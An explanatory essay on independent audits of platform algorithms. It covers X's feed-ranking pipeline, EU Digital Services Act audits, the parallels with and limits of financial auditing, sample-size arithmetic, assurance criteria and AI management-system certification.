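# External audits of the algorithms that run digital platforms

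## What an external audit of a platform's algorithms is

An external audit of a platform's algorithms is an examination by an independent organisation that has access to the company's internal records, data, staff and systems, and publishes an opinion at the end. Digital platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, X and Amazon use algorithms to decide which posts, videos, products and advertisements each person sees, in what order, and which items to take down. Auditors use the word "assurance" for the justified confidence that the published opinion gives people who cannot check the algorithms themselves.

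Outsiders need assurance because they depend on systems that only the company can inspect. A user who misses a friend's post cannot tell whether a ranking model scored it low or a moderation system hid it. An advertiser relies on the platform's word that its ads stay away from violent material. A regulator has to decide whether the company obeys the law, and usually knows less about the system than the company does. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), by a group of four UK regulators called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, describes this as an information asymmetry that is common in regulated industries and much worse where complex algorithms are involved. *Making Audits Meaningful* (Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar, 2020) criticizes platforms for disclosing very little about how their content moderation technology works.

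A company can describe its own algorithms, and X, formerly Twitter, has also published code. In March 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, promised that any interested person would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what X would probably show to users, in a post quoted in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). He also pledged to keep the code current. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* recorded one early update to the ranking weights, but Social Media Today later reported that X had not kept the pledge. When X published a new version in January 2026, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, doubted that it would bring clarity, partly because the role of X's AI model Grok in ranking the feed remained unclear. A more basic problem is that published code does not prove that the company's servers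 run the same code with the same settings, and checking this requires access to the company's internal systems.

Most auditing practice so far comes from the European Union. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms. These are the online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), or the Audit Regulation, sets out how auditors must do and report the work. For each legal duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the company must publish the report, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026.

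### One post, many algorithms

"The algorithm" is a loose name for a chain of systems. The notes that X (2026) published with its code release of 15 May 2026 let readers follow a post along that chain. For example, when somebody posts a video of a street protest, classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) check the post for spam, assign it to a subject and look for breaches of X's rules.

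Then another user opens the "For You" feed, and X gathers candidates for it. One store supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. A retrieval model searches everybody else's posts. It turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), this stage gathered roughly 1,500 posts per request in the 2023 version, about half from followed accounts. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

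The ranking model comes next. For every remaining post it predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The weights are a business decision made outside the model, and they can matter as much as the model. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* records that in August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the one for replies from 13.5 to 5.0. If a post has a 4% chance of drawing a reply, the points it gets for replies fell from 0.54 to 0.20, although the model's prediction did not change.

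X then lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and selects the posts with the highest scores. A final filter removes posts that are deleted, violent or spam. A separate module inserts advertisements and tracks sensitive content around them. Choosing which advertisement to show can require a large separate system. Meta (2026) described a ranking model built only for ads, which has run on Instagram since late 2025.

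The protest video can drop out at half a dozen points, and a person who never sees it cannot tell where it dropped out. The systems also depend on one another. If a classifier wrongly labels the video as violent, its ranking score no longer matters.

X's chain is fairly short compared with Instagram's, which had more than 1,000 machine-learning models according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). Some order the main feed, while others rank comments, identify important notifications or suggest people to tag. Each of these features has its own stages of retrieval, early ranking and late ranking, with experiments running in all of them. Meta was launching more than ten models a week, and its engineers admitted that they had struggled to keep up. Before they built a central register, product teams kept separate lists of the models in use, if any. An auditor of such a company therefore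 has to start with an inventory of its algorithms. The European Commission's Audit Regulation requires the company to explain the relevant algorithmic systems and how they interact before the auditor starts work.

### The company, the auditor and those who rely on the opinion

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is accountants' general standard for giving assurance on matters other than past financial results. It describes a relationship between three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner gathers evidence and either measures that thing against criteria or checks someone else's measurement of it. The intended users are the people whose confidence the conclusion is meant to raise. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains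 that at least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party.

In a DSA audit, the platform company is the responsible party, and the auditor, which may be one firm or a consortium, is the practitioner. The European Commission expects the audit reports to be used for public scrutiny as well as for supervision by the Commission and national regulators.

Writing an audit report for the public is difficult. ICAEW's *Three-party relationship* warns that a report published on a website may reach people who do not fully understand its purpose. It also advises auditors to accept such work only if they can identify a typical user, because otherwise they may be unable to judge whether the criteria suit the purpose. Auditors can identify a typical investor, but a typical user of a social network is much harder to identify, since a parent, a newspaper publisher and a small shop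 may all want to know different things about the same ranking system.

### Reviews that go by the same name

Writers on the subject use "audit" for almost any examination of an algorithm, and three other kinds of review are easy to confuse with an external audit.

In an internal review, a company's own staff check its systems. They have full access and can stop a problem before launch, but the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that their work cannot create public accountability on its own. A regulator's inspection rests on legal powers and can lead to enforcement. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's paper cites the Australian competition authority, whose inspection of the hotel site Trivago found that its ranking favoured hotels paying higher commissions. An outside test needs no cooperation from the company. The same paper describes how the *Wall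 Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts in 2021 to see what TikTok would recommend to them. Such tests can show that something is wrong with the output, but they do not generally explain why.

An external audit is meant to combine an insider's access with an outsider's independence. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues made the same distinction between audits and the data collection that researchers and campaigners sometimes call "independent auditing". In their view, an auditor needs information about the people involved, the design process and the assumptions that went into the system, as well as code and data.

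People disagree about how independent an auditor can be when the company pays, and about what to call such an audit. The German Marshall Fund uses "first-party" for internal work, "second-party" for a report that a company contracts an auditor to produce, and "third-party" for an audit by someone entirely outside the company. It classes the DSA's audits as third-party. *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and the research group AI Forensics, calls them second-party because the platforms choose and pay the auditors. It reserves "third-party" for adversarial tests by people with no contract. On the definitions alone, AlgorithmWatch's label is more accurate, because the European Commission defines the auditor as an organisation that the audited company "has contracted", which fits the German Marshall Fund's own description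 of a second-party audit.

The choice of term matters because "third-party" suggests distance from the company, while "second-party" suggests a client relationship. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, which carry out adversarial tests themselves, were also arguing for funding and legal freedom to do that work. In accounting, ICAEW's guidance allows either the company or the users to hire the auditor, who must demonstrate independence in both cases.

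### How much confidence an opinion carries

An auditor's opinion means little without a standard to judge against. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice. Where a standard exists, the IAASB recognises two levels of assurance, which differ in how much work auditors do and how they word the conclusion.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states directly whether the company complied. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, typically saying that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the company had failed to comply. How much a reader should rely on that conclusion depends on how hard the auditor looked. The standard requires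 the work to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", but this is a low minimum and leaves a lot to professional judgment.

DSA audits must reach reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as "high but not absolute". That definition includes no percentage, so a reader cannot translate a positive opinion into, say, a 95% chance that the company complied.

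Sometimes the auditor cannot get enough evidence for either level. If a qualified conclusion would not be sufficient, the IAASB requires the auditor to withdraw, where the law allows it, or to issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor has reached no conclusion and explains why. A disclaimer is neither an approval nor a finding of a breach.

### What the opinion is about

Two auditors can examine the same feature and answer different questions about it. Article 38 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to assess a person's traits or preferences. Suppose a video platform has a setting for turning off personalised recommendations, and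 its help page says the feed then shows what is popular in the user's country. An auditor's opinion on this setting could be about any of four things.

| Object of the opinion | The auditor's question | What a favourable answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A published statement | Is the help page accurate? | Whether the page covers every system that the law covers |
| An internal control | Did engineers test the switch before each launch, as company rules demand? | Whether the test could have caught a fault |
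| A legal duty | Did every recommender system have an option without profiling? | Whether anybody finds or uses the option |
| An outcome for users | Do people who turn the switch off get a feed that ignores their history? | Whether the feed will still do so after the next update |

A platform's help page can cover much less than the law requires. The DSA, as quoted in Prighter's *General Provisions*, defines a recommender system as any fully or partially automated system that suggests specific information to users or prioritises it. On a platform built like Instagram, that would seem to include the ordering of comments as well as the main feed. A company could therefore describe its main feed accurately on a help page and still break the law elsewhere in the app.

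A control can also mislead by testing the wrong thing. The engineers may have run their test before every launch, and the auditor may have the records to prove it, but if the test only checks that the feed loads, personal history can still affect the ranking. X, for example, says its ranking model works out what is relevant from the user's past likes, replies and shares, so a feed without profiling needs another way to order posts. An auditor can examine the outcome directly by giving two accounts opposite histories, turning profiling off on both and comparing their feeds.

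The object of an audit also determines who does the measuring. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the company or another party measures the subject matter against the criteria, and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. A company that writes the statement for its auditor to check can influence how much the audit covers by keeping the statement narrow.

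Under the DSA, the auditor's opinion is about whether the company met its legal duties. The European Commission expects auditors to examine the company's internal controls and to analyse evidence of compliance themselves, with tests in some cases. Controls and outcomes both serve as evidence for the legal conclusion. Some duties, like the one in Article 38, require a result, while others require an effort, such as the duty to assess systemic risks (harms to society such as the spread of illegal content) and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In the German Marshall Fund's reading, the auditor of that duty checks that the company carried out the assessment and that its measures fit its own findings, but does not reassess the risks. A platform could therefore receive a positive conclusion on this duty in a year when the harm grew.

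## The comparison with financial auditing

Anjum Rahman, a chartered accountant, makes the most direct argument for copying financial audits. *Algorithmic audits*, Rahman's guest article for the New Zealand organisation InternetNZ, proposes that independent auditors examine a platform's algorithms in confidence and publish an opinion on them, as auditors already do with company accounts. Rahman co-chairs the Christchurch Call Advisory Network and is mainly concerned with terrorist and violent extremist content, but the proposal is general. Financial audits depend on agreed principles, standards, a professional body and registered auditors, and Rahman wants the same for audits of platforms.

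### Why shareholders needed auditors

Rahman traces modern financial audits to companies owned by shareholders, who had no direct contact with the management and wanted assurance that the reports they received were accurate.

In Britain such companies multiplied after Parliament repealed a restrictive law in 1825, and allegations of fraud followed. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from a British investigation of the audit market, describes how Parliament responded. A parliamentary committee chaired by William Gladstone argued in 1844 that regular, fairly audited accounts would expose mismanagement, and Parliament made audits compulsory the same year. Auditors could inspect the books at any reasonable time and call on the company's staff for help. But the law did not ensure that auditors were independent or competent, and the system worked badly. Parliament made audits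 optional in 1856. The City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878, having hidden massive losses behind false balance sheets. Audits became compulsory again in 1900 for most companies, although not for banks, and by 1948 auditors needed a recognised qualification or special experience.

Like those shareholders, platform users depend on people they cannot watch, but they have less power because shareholders could vote on who audited the company. A platform audit also has to serve outsiders from the start, whereas financial audits were slow to take account of them. British audit law seems to have had no provision expressly meant to protect outsiders until 1976, when it began requiring auditors who resigned or lost the job to explain the circumstances to creditors as well as shareholders.

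### What a platform audit would copy

Commercial secrecy has been one of the platforms' main objections to audits. Rahman replies that financial auditors see equally sensitive material, including board minutes, payroll data and the software that produces the accounts. The law requires them to keep it confidential, except that they must report illegal conduct to the authorities. After weeks or months of work, they publish only an opinion, generally less than two pages long. A platform's auditor could likewise read the ranking code, the results of internal experiments and managers' messages about them, and then publish a conclusion from which competitors could copy nothing.

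A company can show trade secrets to an auditor who is bound to keep them, which answers the objection that an audit would make them public. But Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, point out that what an auditor learns about how one platform reduces its risks could benefit the auditor's other clients, so companies may still hold documents back or demand very strong guarantees. It is also harder to know what to ask for than in a financial audit, where the records are fairly predictable. An auditor of algorithms has to work out which documents might exist and then push for them.

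The two-page opinion is harder to copy for platform audits. A financial auditor tells readers whether to trust accounts that they can see. Platforms publish reports on risks and content removals, but no comparable account of what their algorithms did during the year, so a short opinion would leave readers unsure what it referred to. Under the DSA, the European Commission requires a much more detailed report that includes the auditor's criteria, methods, analysis of risks and reasons for the sample size.

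Independence comes next in Rahman's scheme. Many accounting firms forbid partners and staff to own any shares in a company they audit, and the rules also cover family holdings and seats on the board. Some countries bar auditors from selling the company any other service, since a firm that depends on that income will hesitate to criticise. The standard cautionary example is Enron, a US energy company that failed in 2001, whose outside auditor, Andersen, also provided it with internal audit and consulting services. For a platform, the equivalent rule would exclude a firm that had designed the company's safety checks or moderated its content. The European Commission tells companies to look for such conflicts. In both fields the company normally pays the auditor, which threatens the auditor's independence whatever other rules apply.

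Standards for platform audits would have to cover the company's work as well as the auditor's. In finance, companies follow accounting standards when they prepare their accounts, and auditors follow separate auditing standards when they check them. For platforms, one set of standards might specify how a company should calculate the share of illegal posts that its moderation system misses, and another might specify how an auditor should check that figure.

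Britain had required audits for 70 years when its accountants set up a body to standardise accounting in 1970. That precedent could encourage people who want platform audits to start before the rules are ready. But *Development of the statutory financial audit* also describes a problem that arose without such rules. In 1967 the manufacturer AEI, resisting a takeover, forecast a profit of £10 million for the year. After the buyer gained control, AEI was found to have made a loss of £4.5 million. Wide differences in accounting practice were part of the problem, and an auditor can do little about a figure that would be different under other accepted methods.

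Finally, on liability, Rahman notes that creditors of failed companies have long sued auditors for negligence, and that New Zealand requires registered financial auditors to carry insurance. The courts do not expect auditors to catch everything. In an 1896 case about a cotton mill, the auditors had accepted a trusted manager's figures for the stock, and the judges held that they had taken reasonable care. One judge called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", who must investigate thoroughly once something looks suspicious. An auditor who accepts an engineer's description of a recommender system is in a similar position to the mill's auditors.

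Lawsuits would probably put less pressure on platform auditors than on financial auditors, because a creditor can state a loss in pounds, while a user would struggle to prove how much a wrong audit opinion about a video feed had harmed them. Platform auditors may still face legal risk. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) at the audit firm BABL AI, warns that without standard practices auditors may be liable for false assurance. An auditor who has no agreed procedure to point to will find it hard to show that the work was careful enough.

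### Controls and samples

Financial auditors can't check every transaction in a large company, so they first look at its internal controls. For example, one employee orders goods, another approves the invoice and a third authorises the payment, which makes it harder for a mistake or a theft to get through. At a platform, one engineer might propose a change to the ranking weights and another approve it, with an automatic test before release. Rahman also proposes that auditors check how accurately the removal algorithms work, including whether they take down material that should have stayed up.

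Moderation algorithms fit this comparison awkwardly because a classifier that detects illegal posts is both one of the company's controls and one of the things the public wants audited. In accounting, a control is easier to separate from the transactions being audited. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, notes that a payment made without the required approval may still be proper. When a classifier misses a death threat, the control failure is much more closely tied to the harm to the user.

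Auditors then test a sample. Rahman explains that in a small organisation they may check everything from a random month, along with all the major transactions of the year. If they find several anomalies, they widen the sample. Rahman accepts that somebody would need to develop methods for choosing samples on platforms, but expects expertise and professional judgment to be enough for this.

### How much checking is enough

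Financial auditors have a simple model for deciding how much testing they need:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls would fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. The auditor can only estimate the first two, but can reduce the third by doing more work. The PCAOB version splits detection risk into one part for broad analytical checks and another for tests of individual items.

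Suppose a platform must tell users why it has removed their posts, and the auditor decides that failures in up to 1% of removals are tolerable. Given the size and complexity of the service, the auditor puts the inherent risk of a higher failure rate at 0.8. The company's controls look moderately good, so the auditor sets control risk at 0.5. Before any testing, the chance that the failure rate exceeds 1% is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To bring audit risk to 5%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125.

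The sample size follows from that figure. If exactly 1% of removals lack an explanation, a removal picked at random has a 99% chance of being fine, and the chance that n of them are all fine is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The auditor needs this chance to be no more than 0.125:

n = ln(0.125) / ln(0.99) ≈ 206.9

So the auditor needs a random sample of 207 removals with no failures. If the failure rate is above 1%, a clean sample of that size is even less likely. The table shows how the required sample size changes with the auditor's other judgments.

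| The auditor's view | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Clean cases needed, 1% tolerated | Clean cases needed, 0.1% tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong controls | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3125 | 116 | 1,163 |
| Moderate controls | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 207 | 2,079 |
| No reliance on controls | 0.8 | 1 | 0.0625 | 276 | 2,772 |
| No reliance on controls or low inherent risk | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 299 | 2,995 |

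An auditor who assumes nothing in the company's favor still needs only 299 cases. The tolerated error rate affects the sample size far more, since cutting it to a tenth makes the sample about ten times larger. It is also the hardest number to defend. On a platform that removes a million posts a day, a 1% error rate means that 10,000 people a day never learn why their post disappeared.

An auditor who wants to be able to accept one failure in the sample, with the same risks, has to plan for 360 cases. The PCAOB gives a similar example for tests of controls. If the tolerable rate is 5%, an auditor may be satisfied with 60 items and no deviations, but two or more deviations may make the risk unacceptable. By the same formula, if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations about 4.6% of the time.

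A favourable opinion can have less than a 95% chance of being right even when the audit risk is 5%. In 1,000 audits with the risks in the first example, 400 companies would have a serious problem, and auditors would miss it in 50 of them. If the other 600 companies all passed, auditors would issue 650 favourable opinions, of which 50, or nearly 8%, would be wrong.

Accountants treat the model with caution. PCAOB calls it a general relationship that leaves out some factors. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes risk assessment as a matter of judgment that can't be measured precisely, so the 0.8 and 0.5 above are opinions rather than measurements.

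The European Commission's Audit Regulation uses the same three risks but prescribes no formula. The auditor must analyse them for every legal duty, set a materiality threshold in words or numbers, and justify the sample. Multiplying the risks would be less straightforward than in accounting, because the Regulation's definitions do not all refer to the same event. Inherent risk is the risk that the company breaks the law, while control risk and detection risk concern misstatements, which are errors or omissions in what the company tells or shows the auditor. Financial auditors look for misstatements in the accounts, but a platform can break the law without misstating anything, as in the earlier example of the help page.

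### What accounts have and algorithms lack

The removals in the example are easy to judge because each one either has an explanation or doesn't, but many of the harms people worry about are much harder to count.

Financial auditors measure errors in money, so they can add an overstated debt to a forgotten invoice and ask whether the total matters. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks every twentieth item on a list of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatement and projects $60,000 for the whole list. The auditor then compares this with the largest error acceptable in the account. A platform might delete a genuine report of police violence, leave up a death threat and show a 13-year-old hours of dieting videos. These errors have no common unit, so an auditor cannot add them up and compare the total with a threshold.

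Financial auditors can also use the size of a transaction to decide where to look, and they can examine every large one individually. The number of views is a rough substitute on a platform, but a threat that only one person reads can still be serious. Rahman notes that a small charity in New Zealand can choose a lighter review because less money is at stake. A small platform can do grave harm to a small group of people, so Rahman would give it a full audit. The DSA requires audits only of very large platforms.

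Accounts also have built-in checks. Under double-entry bookkeeping, a company that buys a £500 server on credit records £500 of new equipment and £500 of new debt, and the books don't balance if a clerk enters only one of them. The supplier also records the sale, and the auditor can ask the supplier to confirm it. When a platform shows somebody a feed, usually only the platform keeps a full record.

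Lawmakers could require platforms to keep records that are easier to audit. Terzis and colleagues recount that founders of the firms now called Deloitte and PwC helped write Britain's railway law of 1868, which required a form of double-entry accounting in which their firms specialised. The firms went on to become major railway auditors. A modern law could require platforms to log ranking decisions in a standard format, but nobody outside the company would hold matching entries to check the logs against.

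Missing entries are a problem even in accounting. The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and that asking customers to confirm recorded debts will not reveal unrecorded ones. The remedy is to start from another source, for example by sampling shipping documents to find sales that a company left out of its books.

On a platform, a list of removed posts doesn't show which illegal posts stayed up, and there may be no equivalent of the shipping documents. Suppose one post in 10,000 is illegal and the platform removes none of them. Its error rate is still only 0.01%, well within a 1% tolerance. A random sample of 207 posts would have only a 2% chance of including any illegal posts. To test the system on 207 illegal posts, an auditor would have to review about two million random posts. User complaints and keyword searches would find illegal posts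 faster, but the sample would no longer be random.

Another difference is that accounting standards settle many arguments about what the right entry is. The DSA requires measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a change to a video feed meets that standard. According to Terzis and colleagues, Google argued while the Audit Regulation was being prepared that different auditors would apply reasonable assurance inconsistently in a field with so few established rules. Booking.com said that other sectors generally reserve reasonable assurance for subjects that are "highly quantitative (and even binary)". Both companies stood to gain from a less demanding audit, but they pointed to a real difference between financial and algorithmic auditing.

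Unsettled rules also undermine the sample-size calculation, which assumes that auditors recognise every error they examine. PCAOB's model treats the risk of overlooking one as negligible in a well-run audit firm. That is reasonable for checking invoices but much less so for deciding whether a joke is hate speech. If the auditor's reviewers recognise only half of the real errors, 207 apparently clean cases leave a detection risk of about 35% instead of 12.5%. The audit risk in the example then rises from 5% to 14%, and the auditor could not tell this from the results.

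Personalisation also makes platforms difficult to audit. Every reader of a balance sheet sees the same figures, but a recommender system gives each user a different feed and may itself change many times during the year, so the auditor has no single output to check.

The PCAOB notes that the size of the population barely affects the sample size needed unless the population is very small, so 207 cases work as well for a billion feeds as for a million. But they support a conclusion only about feeds as a whole, and a system that works well overall can still work badly for a small group. The European Commission therefore suggests that auditors sample from the different groups that personalisation creates, or state a margin of error and explain why it is acceptable. An auditor who wanted 207 clean cases for adults and 207 for minors in each of the EU's 24 official languages would need 9,936 in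 total. Even that sample would miss groups that the system forms from people's behaviour, such as users who linger on videos about weight loss.

### How far auditors' experience with soft judgments helps

Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that financial accounts are less exact than they look. *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009) defines an accounting estimate as an approximation of an amount of money "in the absence of a precise means of measurement". A bank's accounts, for instance, depend on estimates of how many borrowers will repay. IFAC expects auditors to judge whether management's estimates are reasonable, and ICAEW lists the valuation of assets and liabilities among the higher-risk areas of auditors' work. Assurance has also spread beyond financial reporting. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation of certain legal provisions* (2024)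 covers how EU accounting and audit law applies to sustainability reporting.

This experience does carry over to part of a platform audit. An auditor can review a bank's loan estimates without having a single correct answer to compare them with. The auditor looks at the data, the assumptions and the method, and considers whether another informed person could accept them. The European Commission asks for a similar review of a platform's assessment of its systemic risks. The auditor examines how the company identified each risk, which sources it used, how it judged probability and severity, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected.

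A loan estimate is a sum of money that can be checked when the borrower repays or defaults, whereas a platform's claim that a redesign made teenagers less anxious may never be checked in this way. Sustainability reports are a closer parallel because they cover effects on people and the environment, but the EU has written detailed reporting standards for them, and some of their contents have physical units, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide.

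Financial auditors also have a mixed record on matters of judgement. Enron expanded its use of "fair value" accounting, which required it to keep re-estimating the worth of its assets and debts. Its auditor, Andersen, told the board's audit committee that some of the company's practices "push limits", but did not call for any change. Banks with serious weaknesses received clean audit reports immediately before and during the 2008 crisis, according to *Development of the statutory financial audit*. Some of those reports may have met the standards of the time, because an opinion on the accounts gives no assurance that the company will survive. Depositors could still have taken a clean report as a sign that their bank was safe, and users could misread a favourable opinion on a platform's risk assessment in the same way.

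Lawmakers can try to avoid subjective judgments by requiring audits to report measures that can be counted. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with published ratios that compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Lam and colleagues, whose firm carries out these audits, considered the ratios too narrow and added their own criteria on governance and risk assessment. They describe a tool that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. A ratio that counts everyone on the list as selected would miss bias in the order, which is most of what a platform's ranking system determines.

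## Assurance standards and the choice of criteria

New York's lawmakers gave auditors a ratio that is easy to calculate but too narrow. The EU's DSA instead relies on vague terms. It requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner and to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, but an auditor cannot count late decisions or frequent offenders until someone defines those terms.

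*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the auditors had followed ISAE 3000, the accountants' general assurance standard. The standard covers how to run an audit and recognise good criteria, but it contains no criteria for platforms.

### From accepting the work to reporting on it

Under the IAASB's standard ISAE 3000, an auditor may accept a job only if, among other conditions, the subject can be judged consistently, the criteria are suitable and available to readers, and the auditor expects to obtain the necessary evidence. If a condition is not met and the client can't fix the problem, the auditor must decline unless the law requires them to accept, in which case they may not claim to have followed the standard. The DSA requires platforms to hire an auditor but doesn't require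 any firm to accept the work, so a firm that considers the criteria unsuitable can refuse.

Google and Booking.com objected to reasonable assurance, but limited assurance, which gives a weaker opinion, would not solve the problem. Under ISAE 3000, a subject that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance. If auditors cannot judge consistently whether a video feed is safe enough, they will not be able to do so by doing less work.

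The auditor next plans the audit, which involves learning how the company works, examining the design of its controls and checking that they exist. Asking the staff who run the controls is not enough. The auditor also decides how large an error must be to matter. In one of the IAASB's examples, an organisation has complied with nine provisions of a law but not with a tenth one, and the auditor must judge whether it complied with the law as a whole. DSA auditors have less freedom, because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

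Solarova and colleagues list five techniques for gathering evidence: inspection, observation, inquiry, confirmation and re-performance. The IAASB's list adds recalculation and analytical procedures. An auditor could use all seven to find out how quickly a platform decides complaints about removed posts.

| Technique | What the auditor might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the complaints policy and the log of decisions | The company produced both |
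| Observation | Watch moderators work through a queue of complaints | People may work differently with an auditor in the room |
| Inquiry | Ask the head of the team why some complaints take longer | The answer may be mistaken or self-serving |
| Confirmation | Ask users when they received a decision | Many will not reply |
| Recalculation | Work out the delays again from the recorded times | False or missing times stay hidden |
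| Re-performance | Run the company's check for overdue complaints independently | A badly designed check gives the same bad result |
| Analytical procedures | Compare delays by month and by language | An odd pattern still needs an explanation |

When evidence from two sources conflicts, the auditor has to find out why and consider what else the conflict affects. If the auditor plans to rely on a control, ISAE 3000 requires evidence that the control works in practice. The auditor also asks the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of.

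The auditor then weighs the evidence, including anything that contradicts the company's account, and writes the report. The report must identify the criteria, summarise the work and describe any significant limits on what the auditor could measure. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) begins with management's report on whether YouTube complied, followed by the accountants' assurance report. This structure suggests an attestation engagement.

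Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who finds a problem can give a "qualified" conclusion, which is favourable "except for" the stated problem, or an "adverse" one if the problem is both serious and widespread. The DSA's label "positive with comments" means that the company complied and the auditor has remarks or suggestions, but a reader used to company accounts could easily mistake it for a qualified conclusion.

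### Five qualities of a good criterion

The IAASB requires criteria to have five qualities:

- **Relevance:** they help readers make decisions.
- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
- **Neutrality:** they are free from bias.
- **Understandability:** readers can understand the resulting information.

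A platform might propose to show that it decides 95% of complaints "within our normal handling time". This criterion is hard to understand because readers don't know the normal time. It also isn't neutral, because the company could slow down and still pass, or complete, because the other 5% of complaints might wait for months. Changing the phrase to "within 72 hours" makes the criterion clear and lets two auditors get the same result. But the company still chose the number, perhaps because its moderators already meet it.

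Auditors may presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. But the IAASB warns that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria, and some of the DSA's wording is nearly that vague. Auditors should consider who selected the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them. The IAASB considers an audit more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to select the criteria. Facebook's users did not help to select the definitions that Meta gave its auditor.

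### One date or a whole period

Companies that provide IT services, such as payroll systems or cloud storage, often give customers one of two kinds of assurance report. A Type 1 report covers whether the company had suitably designed controls in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six months or a year.

In the earlier example, a second engineer must approve every change to the ranking weights. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might confirm that this approval step existed on 31 May. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would need records of changes from across the year, and might find that engineers had skipped the step during a busy week in December.

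DSA audits are closer to Type 2 because they cover a period. The first YouTube audit ran from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, and Google (2025) published an audit of its app store, Google Play, for the following twelve months. However, these dates do not show how the auditor spread the checks over the period. If a control had failed on 14 of the 278 days in the YouTube audit, an auditor who tested it on one random day would have had a 5% chance of catching the failure. Testing it on 25 different random days would have raised the chance to about 74%.

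Solarova and colleagues criticise the techniques of ISAE 3000 as checks at a single moment, which suit ledgers and approval procedures because these rarely change. The criticism fairly describes watching a moderator at work or reading the current version of the code. It is less fair to the standard as a whole, since the IAASB provides for subjects that cover a period and an auditor can use old logs to look back, to the extent that the platform has kept them.

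### What the newer AI standards cover

ISAE 3000 was not written for AI, so a newer, more specialised standard might seem a better fit. One candidate is ISO/IEC 42006, which the International Organization for Standardization published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It sets rules for the certification bodies that companies can hire to audit their management systems against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including their risks, data and security.

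NABCB, the Indian accreditation board that checks certifiers, reproduces many of these rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits under another name. Every member of the audit team must be able to apply knowledge of AI. Together, the team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. ISAE 3000 is less specific and requires the team to be collectively competent in whatever it examines.

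The certificate gives little information about any one algorithm. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard is mainly about an organisation's practices, whereas a law such as the EU's AI Act is aimed at individual systems. A platform could earn a certificate for assessing its risks carefully and assigning clear responsibilities, and still take three weeks to answer a complaint. AI products are certified under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although ISO allows certifiers to reuse the management certificate there to avoid duplicate testing. The insurance that NABCB checks for is also explicitly not product liability insurance.

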